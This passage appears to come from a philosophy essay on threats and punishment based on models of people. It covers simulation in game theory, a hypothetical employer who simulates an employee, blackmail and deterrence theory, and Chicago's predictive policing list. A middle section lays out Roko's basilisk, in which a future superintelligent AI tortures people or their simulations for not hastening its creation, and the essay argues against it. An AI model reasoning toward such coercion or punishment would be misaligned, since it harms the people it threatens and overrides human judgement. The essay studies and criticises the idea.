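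In other games, simulation harms the simulated player. Kovařík and colleagues (2023) prove that it never helps that player in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. For example, someone who wins by keeping a number secret gains nothing, and may lose, if her opponent can simulate her choice.

Simulation can also harm both players. Suppose two people could start a successful business together, and one would then protect her share of the profits with a password. If her partner can easily simulate her choice of password, he will steal the money. She expects this and refuses to start the business, so neither makes a profit. Both papers show that, for games in general, working out whether simulation will improve the outcome is computationally hard.

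A person can even gain from being simulated, at the simulator's expense. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver simulates the other and learns that she will drive straight on, his best response is to swerve. If someone pays him more than the simulation costs him, the equilibrium in which she swerves for him disappears.

If Ada's model refuses to work unpaid overtime, her employer learns that he would have to spend $2,000 replacing her and get nothing in return, so he should drop the demand. This prediction relies on an assumption in the 2023 results that the simulator always makes the best response for himself once he knows what the other player will do. Such a simulator never carries out a threat that would leave him worse off. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption limits how widely their results apply.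 An employer who has publicly committed to dismissing anyone who refuses may do so despite the cost. Ada could try to commit to refusing before he makes that commitment, but only if she knows that he is modelling her.

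## Roko's basilisk as a threat built on models

The threatener in Roko's basilisk doesn't exist yet, so it can't tell its target about the threat, as Ada's employer does, or send a letter, as the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail does. If the threat works at all, it works because each side has a model of the other.

### What Roko posted

On 23 July 2010, a user called Roko posted the argument on LessWrong, an online forum founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose people build a benevolent superintelligent AI that can prevent most deaths. About 150,000 people die every day, so the AI would do more good if it arrived sooner. Roko suggested that it might therefore have committed itself to punishing anyone who knew about threats to humanity's survival but gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them. People who expected this punishment would give more. The argument later took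 its name from the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because hearing about the AI would supposedly put people in danger.

Roko was arguing against building such an AI. Yudkowsky had proposed that a superintelligence should pursue human goals in a way that allowed for moral progress, an idea he called coherent extrapolated volition. According to the LessWrong wiki, Roko concluded that nobody should build a powerful AI that reasons like a utilitarian about such goals, because it would harm people. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, he also suggested that worried donors could escape the threat cheaply by buying a lottery ticket and firmly committing to donate any winnings. If every quantum possibility is real, some version of each donor would win and pay.

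Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post within hours and banned the subject. *Don't read this post* (Singler, 2016) quotes the notice that replaced it, which claimed "actual psychological damage to at least some readers." The ban lasted until October 2015 and made the argument far more famous.

It also led many outsiders to assume that LessWrong's users believed Roko, though according to the wiki the users generally rejected his argument at the time. Yudkowsky later explained that he had never expected a benevolent AI to torture anyone, but had feared that some variant of the idea might work and saw no benefit to readers in spreading it. Roko wanted to replace Yudkowsky's proposal with one that couldn't use such threats, though it is a common mistake to think he wanted to frighten people into donating.

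In a 2016 survey of LessWrong readers and former readers, 142 of 1,606 respondents said they had felt anxious about Roko's basilisk. Another 189 said they had, but only because they worried about everything. The respondents volunteered, so they may not be typical, and someone can be anxious about an argument without accepting it.

### A threat without a message

The wiki explains the mechanism with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives before Bob, whose program makes him do things she likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice knows his program exactly and is certain that he will exist, so she can work out what he will do. She leaves him the money, although he has never asked for it.

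This depends on how Bob makes decisions. By the time he exists, Alice has either left the money or kept it. Under causal decision theory, he would see no point in punishing her, and Alice could tell this from his program and keep her money. But if Bob uses timeless decision theory, an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's that resembles functional decision theory, he treats his choice as linked to Alice's prediction, because she has worked through the same program in her head. If he is the kind of agent who would punish her, she has a reason to pay him.

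Applied to a future AI, the argument runs:

- (R1) A benevolent superintelligence will probably exist, and would do more good if it existed sooner.
- (R2) It can model past people well enough to tell who knew about it, who failed to help and who would have given in to a threat.
- (R3) Those people can model the AI well enough for their choices to depend on whether it would really punish them.
- (R4) Enough of them would give in to make the threat worthwhile.
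- (R5) It can punish the people who didn't help, or simulations of them whose suffering the originals would want to prevent.
- (R6) So it will punish those who didn't help.

The AI models people in (R2), people model the AI in (R3), and the punishment may fall on a model in (R5). In Roko's version, the AI might simulate someone to predict what she would do, then punish the same simulation to influence the original. Ada's employer watches a model of her but threatens Ada herself, whereas this AI would hurt the model it watches. If the original doesn't care what happens to the simulation, (R5) is false and the threat gives her no reason to help. Whether she should care depends partly on the theories of identity discussed earlier.

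### Whether the AI would have a reason to punish

The most obvious objection is that once the AI exists, punishing people can't make it exist any sooner. Yudkowsky makes this objection but doesn't think it is enough. Under his theory, an agent may keep a commitment that is no longer useful to keep, because other agents may have relied on predicting that it would. Anyone who accepts that reasoning for promises can't reject it for threats simply because the past is fixed.

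Yudkowsky next objects to (R3). Alice's choice depends on Bob's only because she knows his program. In 2014, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to get themselves blackmailed this way even if they tried. He added that the AI would prefer to have people believe in the threat without having to carry it out.

Suppose 1,000 people read the argument online, and 100 of them donate out of fear. Those 100 are reacting to the argument itself, so they would have given just as much if the future AI was never going to punish anyone. Punishing the other 900 would therefore use up resources and gain nothing. Punishment would be worthwhile only if some people could tell an AI that would carry out the threat from one that wouldn't, and donated only because of that difference.

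*Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a LessWrong post for people distressed by the basilisk, similarly argues that vaguely imagining an AI isn't the same as modelling it. But the post quotes Andrew Critch, who thinks advanced agents would predict one another with short proofs rather than simulations that need a lot of computation. If he is right, people might not need to simulate the AI in full, but they would still need to prove something about a program that nobody has written. A commenter warns that this reassurance may not hold once advanced AI exists. That seems right, since two AIs might be able to inspect each other's programs as Alice inspects Bob's.

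(R2) is also doubtful. Much of the information needed to reconstruct someone's mind may be lost by the time the AI exists. Donation records might show who gave money, but not who would have given more under threat. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a 2026 post that LessWrong users voted down, suggests that the AI could work at several levels of detail. It might search the internet for people who had discussed the basilisk and defied it, or simulate roughly average minds having the same thoughts. But a simulation of an average mind, like a model of Ada that ignored her resolution to be honest, wouldn't change with any one person's decision, so donating couldn't protect that person.

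Yudkowsky's answer to (R4) is to refuse blackmail, as in Mechanical Blackmail, while still accepting trades that benefit both sides. The refusal doesn't even have to be certain. In an example about bargaining rather than the basilisk, Yudkowsky thinks $5 would be a fair share for the other player, who demands $6 and threatens to leave them both with nothing. Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. On average, the demand then brings in slightly less than

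5/6 × $6 = $5,

so the other player would have done better to ask for the fair amount.

According to the wiki, nobody has formally worked out which decision theories resist blackmail, or in what circumstances. The 2026 post points out that many people remain frightened despite the arguments against the basilisk, so an AI might threaten everyone to influence those who would give in. This is a fair objection to relying on one's own refusal to give in. But unless those people's fear depends on what the AI will really do, the AI can benefit from it without punishing anyone.

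The post also answers the objection that punishment would use too many resources. The AI could use fewer by punishing people in only a few randomly chosen universes. Even those resources would be wasted, though, if the punishment achieved nothing.

### Pascal's wager and rival AIs

Many people have compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent because a believer loses little if God doesn't exist, while an unbeliever risks hell if God does. In The Last Word on Nothing's *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler calls Roko's story "an example of implicit religion", meaning roughly that it takes a religious form without belonging to a religion.

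The standard reply to Pascal is that there are many possible gods, and one of them might punish people who believe only out of self-interest. Similarly, there are many possible AIs, and one might punish people for helping another. Let *p* be the probability of an AI that punishes people for not helping, *q* the probability of one that punishes people for helping, *L* the harm either would inflict and *c* the cost of helping. If nothing else matters, helping is worthwhile only when

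(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*.

If *p* and *q* are equal, helping takes resources and doesn't reduce the danger. Yudkowsky mentioned the possibility of an opposing AI in the original discussion, and Roko accepted in 2020 that the basilisk has the same problem as Pascal's wager.

The 2026 post replies that the two cases differ because humans might build the AI on Earth within a few decades, which makes it less remote than Pascal's possible gods, and because rival AIs might find ways to cooperate. *p* and *q* needn't be equal, but evidence that an AI will exist soon isn't evidence about what it would punish people for. If *L* is enormous, the decision depends on a tiny difference between two probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate, and *q* could be larger.

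### Whether good results would justify the punishment

Suppose these objections fail, and people help create the AI a day earlier because they expect punishment, which saves 150,000 lives. The AI then tortures 1,000 people who knew about it and didn't help enough. Roko called this "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian."

A consequentialist who judges each act separately should oppose the torture, because the AI has already saved the lives and hurting people now won't save any more. Someone who judges whole policies could defend it, because the expectation that the AI would carry out its threat saved the lives. But they would have to compare the policy with others, such as rewarding people who help and leaving everyone else alone. They would also have to consider that the threat gives people a reason to avoid learning about dangers to humanity, and that those who learn about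 the threat might try to stop anyone from building the AI, as Roko wanted. Yudkowsky said that if he expected a design to torture people, he would build a different AI.

He also denied that such an AI would be friendly or utilitarian, since torture and blackmail are contrary to common human values. This is a good reply for an AI designed to follow those values, but it is less convincing for a utilitarian one, because utilitarianism can require things that most people find abhorrent. A commenter on the wiki page imagines self-driving cars that would save 600,000 lives a year if people didn't oppose them, and asks why a utilitarian AI wouldn't kill 100,000 opponents a year for a net gain of 500,000 lives. Anyone who finds that monstrous already thinks that good results don't always justify harming people.

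The main objection is that those who didn't help may have done nothing wrong. Ada has a duty not to steal, but people don't usually have a duty to finance an invention. The best argument for such a duty compares people who don't donate to someone who lets a child drown to avoid getting his clothes wet. If a small donation would certainly save thousands of lives, withholding it might be wrong. But Roko's AI would demand all of a person's disposable income, and would punish someone who gave half. Donors also can't be sure whether their money will bring about a good AI, a dangerous one or nothing at all. The science fiction writer Charles Stross points out that if the AI develops from a series of earlier AIs, people today will have contributed to it only very indirectly. He compares punishing them for its late arrival to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having a child.

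The AI's threat differs from a government's threat to punish people who refuse to pay taxes, which a defender could cite as a precedent because taxes also help others. Tax laws tell people in advance how much they owe and usually let them challenge the bill, but the AI's victims would have received no such notice. People who had read Roko's post would have known about the threat only as a stranger's guess about one of many possible AIs. They couldn't have known that this AI's rule would ever exist, let alone that it would take precedence over a rival AI's rule.

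Punishing only people who knew about the AI doesn't make the policy fair either. Someone who had never thought about humanity's survival would be safe, while someone who read the post and gave away 90% of her disposable income could still be punished. Explaining the argument to a friend would also expose the friend to punishment. This helps explain why Yudkowsky was so angry that Roko, who thought the threat might be real, had posted it in public.

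Even if people had a duty to donate, it would not follow that the AI could justifiably torture them. On Tadros's duty view, it could make them bear only the burden that their duty required, which was to give money. Once the AI exists, neither their money nor their suffering can help to create it.

The punishment is even harder to defend if it falls on a simulation. Suppose the AI simulates Ada as she was in 2010, watches the simulated Ada keep her savings, and tortures her for it. Unlike Ada's employer, the AI doesn't need to show that one person is responsible for another's choice, because the simulated Ada, if she is a person, made this choice herself. But her savings were simulated too, and donating them couldn't have brought the AI into existence sooner, because it was already running the simulation.

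## Who may threaten or punish on the strength of a model

Even if someone had neglected a duty to finance Roko's AI, that wouldn't explain what entitled the AI to punish her. Ada's employer has the same gap in his argument. Even if Ada is liable to punishment, he still needs premise (4), that it is permissible to threaten a liable person with the punishment, and premise (5), that he has the standing to make the threat and carry it out.

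### What is wrong with a threat that nobody carries out

A successful threat never leads to the threatened harm, so the harm can't be what makes the threat wrong. White (2017), in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, imagines that Green tells Brown to stay out of Malibu or he'll be sorry. Brown stays away, and Green never touches him. Most people would still say that Green has wronged Brown.

A supervisor may threaten to fire an employee unless he hands in his reports by the end of the day, because she has a right to fire him. She may not threaten to slash his tyres, because she has no right to damage his car. This holds even if he would much rather lose the tyres than the job, in which case the impermissible threat puts less pressure on him. The example counts against the explanation that Brown's choice wasn't free.

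The threatener's readiness to do wrong might explain why some threats are wrong, but it doesn't explain why bluffs are. Someone who threatens to break a man's finger seems to wrong him in the same way whether or not she means it. The wrong also can't simply be that a threat removes an option. If a woman threatens to pour beer on you for sitting at the bar, you can no longer both sit there and stay dry, but she could also rule out that combination, without wronging you, by taking the last stool.

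In White's own view, a coercive threat shifts responsibility onto the victim. A mugger is responsible for making sure she doesn't shoot anyone. When she demands a wallet at gunpoint, she refuses that responsibility, and her victim has to prevent the shooting by handing over his money. He shouldn't have to bear that burden, even if she never fires. A bystander who warns him about the mugger also gives him something to worry about, but doesn't refuse any responsibility of her own.

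A basketball coach who threatens to make late players run laps isn't making them act to avoid being wronged, because she is entitled to make them run. The same is true of Ada's employer when he makes the deterrent threat, "Steal and I will punish you," as long as dismissal is a fair response to a real theft. But if dismissing Ada for her model's theft would wrong her, then with the leverage threat he is making her work unpaid overtime to stop him from wronging her. The punitive threat doesn't require her to do anything, so it isn't coercive in White's sense, and the main objection is to the punishment itself.

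White thinks good reasons can sometimes outweigh this kind of objection. In one of his examples, you try to stop a friend from cheating on his spouse by falsely threatening to cheat on your own. Preventing a real wrong may justify a threat, but only as a last resort, so an employer who can lock his vault instead isn't justified in making one.

### The blackmail puzzle

Blackmail is an exception to premise (4), because it can be wrong even when the blackmailer is entitled to do what he threatens. It is hard to explain why. Katz (1993), in *Blackmail and Other Forms of Arm-Twisting*, describes a man called Busybody who threatens to tell Philanderer's wife about her husband's affairs unless Philanderer pays him $10,000. Busybody could legally tell her, threaten to tell her without asking for money, or ask for money without mentioning the affairs. He commits a crime only when he combines the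 threat with the demand for money.

Gordon (1993) replies in *Truth and Consequences* that this is surprising but not contradictory, because a right to do something doesn't include a right to threaten to do it. Disclosure informs Philanderer's wife, while the threat is meant to make Philanderer act. This distinction removes the appearance of paradox but doesn't explain what is wrong with the threat.

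White's account can explain this too. Suppose Red knows that Gold is having an affair. Red may be permitted to tell her spouse, but he ought first to consider whether the reasons for telling justify the pain it would cause. If he offers to keep quiet for money, he bases his decision on whether Gold will pay rather than on those considerations. White finds it less objectionable for Red to threaten to tell unless Gold confesses, because that demand is still connected to the reason for telling.

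The same distinction applies to what the employer might demand from Ada. Even if he were entitled to dismiss her, he would have to judge whether a simulated theft was serious enough to justify taking away her livelihood. When he offers to forget the theft in return for overtime, he bases the decision on her willingness to work instead of on how serious the theft was. "Take a colleague into the vault with you, or I will move you to another job" is easier to defend, because the demand addresses the danger that supposedly justifies the penalty.

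In what Gordon calls the central case of blackmail, someone acquires information only to extract money or some other advantage, and would not otherwise want to publish it. The victim would be better off if the blackmailer had left her alone. An employer who builds a model of Ada to get free overtime fits this description. He also goes further than Busybody, who discovered an affair that had happened, because the employer produced the embarrassing event himself.

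The employer might try to disguise the threat as a warning. In one of Katz's cases, Mildred wants to keep a rival actress, Abigail, away from an audition. She posts Abigail's husband a letter about Abigail's infidelities, then tells Abigail that it will arrive that morning. Abigail stays at home to intercept it. Similarly, the employer could schedule a report of the simulated theft for Saturday morning and mention to Ada that anyone working overtime then could delete it. On White's account, this hardly improves the employer's position, because he created the danger and could remove it himself, but has left that to Ada.

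### Threats that it would be wrong to carry out

Philosophers have also asked whether it can be right to threaten to do something that would be wrong to do. Many opponents of nuclear deterrence thought it could not, relying on the Wrongful Intentions Principle. *Nuclear Deterrence and Wrongful Intentions* (1989) explains that, under this principle, it is wrong even to plan to do something in a future situation if doing it then would be wrong.

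Gregory Kavka argued in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to act on. He imagined a nation that can probably prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. Forming that intention would very likely prevent the attack, but actually retaliating would be wrong because it would kill many millions of innocent civilians and might destroy the human race. Kavka also noticed that a rational and good leader might be unable to form the intention, since she would know that she would have conclusive reasons not to follow through.

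In *Deterrence and Deontology*, Jeff McMahan also doubts the argument from wrongful intentions, although he thinks there are other strong arguments against nuclear deterrence. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, David Lewis warns that few cases of deterrence are like Kavka's. A deterrent intention may be wrong simply because it is too risky or unlikely to work.

Ada's case is very different from Kavka's, which involves an extremely harmful offence and no better way to prevent it. But suppose a model predicts that someone will release a deadly virus, and only a sincere threat to punish her innocent brother would stop her. Kavka's argument might justify making that threat, but it wouldn't justify punishing the brother if she released the virus anyway. So a modeller who is right to make a threat still needs a separate argument for carrying it out.

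### Quinn's automatic punishing devices

Warren Quinn tried to supply that argument for ordinary punishment. Quinn thought that nobody seriously doubts the usefulness of punishing criminals. The difficulty is to explain what gives some adults the right to make another adult suffer. In *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish* (1985), he derived this right from the right of self-protection. His argument has four steps:

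- People may protect themselves by threatening to punish anyone who wrongs them.
- If they had machines that detected offences and punished the offenders automatically, they could protect themselves by installing those machines and telling everyone about them.
- Making a threat and then carrying it out by hand is morally equivalent to installing such a machine.
- So if it doesn't violate a person's rights to threaten her with a punishment for an offence, it doesn't violate her rights to punish her when she commits it.

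In *The Justification of Deterrent Violence* (1990), Daniel Farrell explains why the second step is attractive. The machine makes innocent people safer, and if it deters everyone, it hurts nobody. It makes other people less safe only if they choose to do wrong, which they have no right to do.

Larry Alexander had used a similar device in *The Doomsday Machine* (1980). His imaginary satellite identifies and disintegrates everyone who knowingly commits a crime without an excuse, even if the crime is only overparking. Alexander thinks this could be permissible if the person has no right to do whatever triggers the harm (the wrongful act principle) and has adequate warning (the notice principle). He even argues that a sheriff could clear five hundred sunbathers from a courthouse lawn by announcing that an automatic machine gun will open fire in five minutes. *Threats and Preemptive Practices*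 (Finkelstein 1999) treats this result as a reason to look for tighter limits. Quinn's account can supply one, because it ties threats to what self-defence would allow.

The third step is the weakest. Cogley (2017), in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, points out that people who install a machine only foresee the harm it will do, whereas people who punish offenders themselves intend it. Finkelstein objects that the machine combines the decision to threaten and the decision to punish. An ordinary threatener has to decide again after the offence, and Quinn was supposed to be justifying that second decision.

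Farrell's desert island example shows why enforcing a threat needs its own justification. A woman threatens to kill the only other inhabitant if he tries to kill her. He tries and fails, then has a complete change of heart, and she has conclusive evidence that he will never be dangerous again. A machine that enforced the threat automatically would already have killed him, but if she kills him herself now, she protects nobody. Farrell thinks she was right to make the threat but would be wrong to enforce it, unless we appeal to some idea of retribution. On his view, she could enforce it if not doing so would leave her open to further attacks, for instance because nobody would believe her next threat.

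### Changing the trigger

Even if we accept Quinn's whole argument, it supports Ada's employer only if the model's theft can replace her own as the trigger for dismissal. Suppose the firm installs a device in the vault that detects a theft and automatically dismisses the thief. Everyone knows about the device, and Ada will keep her job if she leaves the $500 where it is. The firm then rewires the device to monitor the simulation, so that it dismisses Ada if her model steals.

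The first device meets Farrell's conditions. Whether Ada suffers the penalty depends entirely on whether she chooses to do wrong, and she knows this. With the second, she could understand all the wiring and still be unable to protect herself by behaving well. The second device also fails both of Alexander's tests. Ada has done nothing to trigger the penalty, and telling her about the device gives her no instruction that she could follow. Alexander worries about strict liability, which punishes even people who had no way of knowing that they were breaking the law. Those people, unlike Ada, had at least done something.

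Rewiring the device also changes who bears the risk. An honest employee is at risk from the original device only if it malfunctions. If the rewired device uses the 85% accurate model from the earlier example, each honest employee has a 15% chance of losing her job, however she behaves. Farrell justified the machine on the grounds that it puts the risk on wrongdoers to protect the innocent, but most of the people the rewired device picked out would be honest, as in the earlier example.

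The firm might answer by making the model perfect. The model would include Ada's latest resolutions and everything she knows about the device, and would steal only if she would. Nobody who would leave the money alone would lose her job, so perhaps Ada could avoid dismissal by being honest. This is the best version of the firm's argument, but it still doesn't fit Quinn's. Quinn's machines take nothing that people have a right to keep, because nobody has a right to steal. But Ada is within her rights on Monday, even though she hasn't yet resisted Friday's temptation. If the device dismisses her then, she loses her job without ever having stolen the money.

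The rewired device could deter someone if the model is an emulation. An emulation that remembers Ada's life might care what happens to her and leave the money alone to save her job. But the firm would then be controlling one person by threatening another. Farrell allows deterrent threats only against potential wrongdoers, not against innocent people they care about. Cogley draws the same line when he considers a state that could deter more criminals by punishing their children too. He thinks it is fair to shift harm only onto the people whose wrongdoing made it inevitable that someone would suffer. This rules out punishing the children, even if it would spare a larger number of innocent victims.

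### Where standing comes from

Premise (5) concerns who may punish. John Locke gave the most permissive answer in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argued that in a state of nature, where there is no government, anyone may punish a person who breaks the moral law, although only the injured person may also claim compensation. On this view, Ada's employer could punish her without being an official or a victim, but only for an offence, and she hasn't committed one.

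Locke also thought that people should hand the right to punish over to a government because they judge badly in their own cases. The employer is both complainant and judge, and he produced the main evidence. And he cannot use Farrell's argument that someone in a state of nature may punish an attacker to discourage others who saw the attack, because nobody learns from an unpunished simulated theft that the firm's real money is easy to take.

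A second possible source of standing is political authority. Cogley counts something as legal punishment only if an authorised state official imposes it in response to a prohibited act. Nino, in *A consensual theory of punishment*, connects that authority with the offender's choice by arguing that someone who voluntarily commits a crime, knowing that it makes her liable to punishment, consents to that liability. This is possible only if the law is published beforehand. It also requires her to commit the crime, since her model can't consent for her.

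The firm could imitate a published law by adding a rule to its handbook: "We dismiss any employee whose model steals." But notice is fair only if people can use it to avoid punishment. Finkelstein discusses an old common-law rule that allowed the police to shoot fleeing suspected felons, which the US Supreme Court later restricted to suspects who appeared dangerous. The old rule was harsh, but it required the police to order the suspect to stop and warn him first. He could save himself by obeying, whereas the handbook gives Ada no order she can obey to keep her job.

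In most of the United States, an employer can end a job for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so he may be free to dismiss Ada because of a simulation. But that power doesn't give him the authority to condemn her. If he records that he dismissed her for theft, he is also saying something false about her.

His last resort is to appeal to a victim's claim. Gordon, discussing whether a blackmailer's victim deserves to suffer, asks whether the victim deserves this particular harm from this particular person. An employer whose money was stolen can say, as a stranger can't, that the money was his, but Ada's employer has lost no money. Otsuka (1996), in *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*, argues that other people, including officials, may punish to vindicate a victim's right to protection. If he is right, a victim's claim can give others standing to punish, but only if there is an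 actual victim.

The emulation that transferred $500 of real money gave the employer a claim to recover it from the emulation, or from Ada if the money had ended up in her account. That claim does not by itself entitle the employer to punish whoever holds the money.

People needn't wait for an attack before defending themselves, so the employer may say that he is acting in self-defence as a future victim. But self-defence has limits. In Cogley's example, Chris attacks Kari because she won't give him any of her marijuana. If she could escape by blowing smoke in his face, she would not be permitted to injure him. The employer can likewise protect himself by locking the vault.

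### Authority from having made the model

Making the model gives the employer no authority over Ada. He might argue that it does, since makers control many of the things they make, and Locke held that human beings belong to God because God made them. If the model is only a program, the employer can edit it or delete it, subject to whatever rights Ada has over her messages. He also wrote the rules of the simulated vault and can decide what happens to a character who breaks them. But a novelist can likewise send a character to prison for theft without gaining any power over the neighbour on whom she based him.

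Even this limited authority is doubtful if the model is an emulation, which we have assumed is a person. Parents make children, but Quinn explains their right to punish by their task of raising a dependent child, and he denies that a community has the same task towards its adult members. The emulation wakes up with an adult's mind, most of which came from Ada. The employer brought a person into existence in a room with no exit, and so seems to have duties to her before any right to punish her.

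The more authority he claims for having created the situation, the more responsibility he has for what happened in it. He chose how much money to put in the simulated vault, removed the witnesses and decided when to let the model in.

### What can defeat standing

That responsibility matters because people who help to bring about a wrong are badly placed to condemn it. American law applies a related idea when the police induce someone to commit a crime. In federal courts, the defence of entrapment depends largely on predisposition, meaning whether the defendant was ready to commit the crime before government agents approached him. In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), a man being treated for drug addiction gave in after an informer repeatedly asked him for drugs. The Supreme Court found entrapment and did not accept the man's drug convictions from five and nine years earlier as proof that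 he had been ready to sell.

This test doesn't help the employer, even if his model steals at the first opportunity and so seems to show predisposition. Predisposition isn't an offence but a reason to reject an excuse from someone who committed one, and Ada doesn't need an excuse. *Sherman* is also a warning against inferring present readiness from an old record, and the employer built his model from one. If he had to run many temptations before one succeeded, that suggests she wasn't ready to steal.

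The Model Penal Code uses a different test, based on whether police methods created a substantial risk that people who weren't already prepared to commit the crime would commit it. The employer could apply a version of this test by running models of his colleagues in the same vault. If half of them steal, a theft by Ada's model is better explained by the vault than by anything particular to Ada.

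Entrapment is a defence against the state, so courts wouldn't usually apply it to a private employer, but the moral point doesn't depend on that. Still, if Ada really steals on Friday, she can't excuse herself by saying that her employer left the money out. His carelessness would give him less right to be indignant, but someone else at the firm could still dismiss her.

Modelling Ada without her consent gives her a separate complaint. Using her private messages may wrong her even if the model never predicts a theft. When the police obtain evidence illegally, an American court may exclude it, but that doesn't make the defendant innocent. Similarly, how the employer got the messages affects whether he may rely on the model, but not whether its prediction is true.

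The employer could ask for Ada's consent, but it would have to be genuine. Katz discusses police who stop an airline passenger without legal grounds and say that they will detain him until they get a warrant unless he agrees to a search. The passenger was already entitled to leave, so agreeing to the search in order to go doesn't count as consent. Ada's agreement wouldn't count either if the employer had no right to suspend her and threatened to do so unless she agreed to be modelled. It might count if he offered her a new, better-paid job on that condition. Even then, she would have agreed to let him make predictions about her, not to answer for whatever the model does.

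An employer can also lose his standing through hypocrisy. If he pads his own expenses, Ada can reasonably ask what entitles him to lecture her about honesty. The case is more revealing if he has never stolen anything but a model of him would rob the vault. If he denies that his model's theft is his, he must also deny that her model's theft is hers. If he refuses to let anyone model him, he exempts himself from a test whose result he treats as proof of guilt in others. He could avoid hypocrisy by running a model of himself and resigning if it stole, but that wouldn't make Ada liable for what her model did.

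He may still protect the money despite these defects. A hypocrite may lock his vault, and so may someone who has read messages he had no right to read. The defects do count against him when he condemns Ada, because he is then claiming a moral authority that he doesn't claim by locking a vault.

### The fidelity problem

The employer needs a much better model to have any chance of justifying punishment. The employer could improve the model by reproducing more of Ada's mind, such as what she remembers about the firm, how she weighs money against loyalty and whether she would lose her nerve at the vault door. Each addition could make the model's theft better evidence about her, but it could also make the model more likely to be a subject, someone with experiences whom the employer can wrong. An exact emulation would provide the best evidence, with the greatest risk of wronging a subject.

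The test itself would require him to treat that subject badly. An emulation that knew it was in a simulation might leave the money alone for that reason, so he would have to make it believe it was Ada on an ordinary Friday. He would also have to decide what to do with it afterwards, and deleting it might be killing someone.

Repeating the test increases the possible harm. Suppose there is a 1% chance that models of a certain kind are subjects. If the employer runs one of them 1,000 times, starting afresh each time, there is a 1% chance that he has deceived and deleted a thousand people, or the same person a thousand times. Either would be far more serious than the theft of $500. He could reduce the danger by running the model less often or in less detail, but he would usually learn less about Ada.

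Ada's consent before the scan may not solve the problem, even if it carries over to the emulation. If guilt for the petty cash passes to both the woman and the emulation, perhaps consent does too, and the emulation would wake up as someone who had agreed to the test. But people who agree to take part in an experiment can normally change their minds and leave, and the emulation cannot leave. The employer would probably also have to erase its memory of agreeing, since otherwise it would know that it was being tested. Without that memory, it would not know that there was anything to withdraw from.

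The problem is especially awkward for the direct route, because the employer can say that somebody stole in the simulation only if somebody was there. But in that case, he really deceived and confined the person he accuses, while the loss he complains about is imaginary.

If the employer relies on prediction, he may not need a detailed copy of Ada. An old friend may know exactly what Ada would do without having a copy of her in mind. If Ada had stolen every payday for years, a simple behavioural model could predict the next theft from her record. Such a model might not predict how she would respond to a temptation she had never faced, which is when a simulation would be most useful. The employer needs a precise prediction only if he intends to punish her. A rough estimate is enough to decide whether to send a colleague into the vault with her.

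## Police warnings based on individual predictions

Police in Chicago and in Pasco County, Florida, have made forecasts about named people and then gone to their homes. Both forces used scores calculated mainly from police records, not anything like the simulation of Ada. But like Ada's employer, they had to decide whether a forecast was a reason to speak to someone, watch them or penalise them.

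### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2012 the Chicago police began using models built by researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology to predict who would be involved in gun violence. According to *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), the first version of the resulting list scored people by their links to homicide victims. A man had a first-degree link if police had arrested him together with someone who later became a homicide victim. He had a second-degree link if he shared an arrest with someone who had shared another arrest with a future victim. The model added up the links from the previous five years, gave recent ones more weight, and raised the estimated risk more steeply as the links accumulated. For some people it put the odds of becoming a victim at thousands of times those of the general public. Because figures that high were partly a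 product of the formula, the highest score was "500+".

This was a forecast of who would be killed. It didn't estimate anyone's chance of shooting somebody else, so it couldn't support premise (2\*), that the original will or would commit the offence. The police still treated the people on the list as "persons of interest." Later versions predicted whether someone would become a "party to violence" within 18 months, which included both victims and offenders in shootings. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), these versions used people's age at their latest arrest, their arrests for weapons and violence, and how many times they had been shot or assaulted. By July 2018, nearly 400,000 people had a score.

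The police used the scores to help choose people for "custom notifications," which were meant to warn them and connect them with social services. In the 2013 pilot, one of the city's 22 districts visited people and issued letters. The commander or her representative went with someone from a charity for former offenders, and they told the person or his family that he was at heightened risk of being killed. Under the pilot's directive, quoted by MeriTalk, people were also supposed to hear about "the law enforcement consequences for deciding to engage or continue in gun violence."

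The first message is only a warning, while the second is a deterrent threat, like "Steal and I will punish you." The forecast only determines who receives the threat, and those people can avoid the penalty by not shooting anyone. The list would have been fairly easy to defend if police had used it only in this way.

But the inspector general found that, under the department's rules, people who had received a notification could also face harsher charges after a later arrest, even if no court had ever convicted them. Suppose two men commit the same gun offence, and the police had visited only one of them, because of his score. If prosecutors charge that man more severely, the forecast has affected his punishment. The police could reply that the extra severity is for ignoring a personal warning, but the other man also knew that gun crime was illegal. The main difference between them is that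 one had a high score, perhaps because people he was once arrested with had died.

Police also used the scores in ways that officers may never have mentioned during visits. District commanders could use them as one of ten criteria for a programme that sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders. From March 2015, officers also recorded them in arrest reports.

### What the RAND evaluation found

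Saunders and her colleagues at the research organisation RAND evaluated the 2013 pilot, which put 426 people on the list. The police had planned to include the 20 highest scorers in each district and everyone with a score of 500 or more. But some districts had few high scorers, and headquarters used its own judgement about whom to include, so many people with scores similar to those of listed people stayed off the list and could serve as a comparison group. The researchers started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim, then weighted them to resemble the listed people in age, arrests and earlier contact with the police. Weighting reduced the group's effective sample size to 273. The listed people still had somewhat higher risk scores, which the researchers adjusted for separately.

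The study detected no difference between the listed people and the matched group in how likely they were to become victims of a shooting or homicide over the following year. Homicides in the city fell, but they had already been falling before the list existed. Listed people were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. This is weak evidence of a large effect, because it is based on nine arrests among the listed people and five in the matched group, and it was the only significant result among five outcomes.

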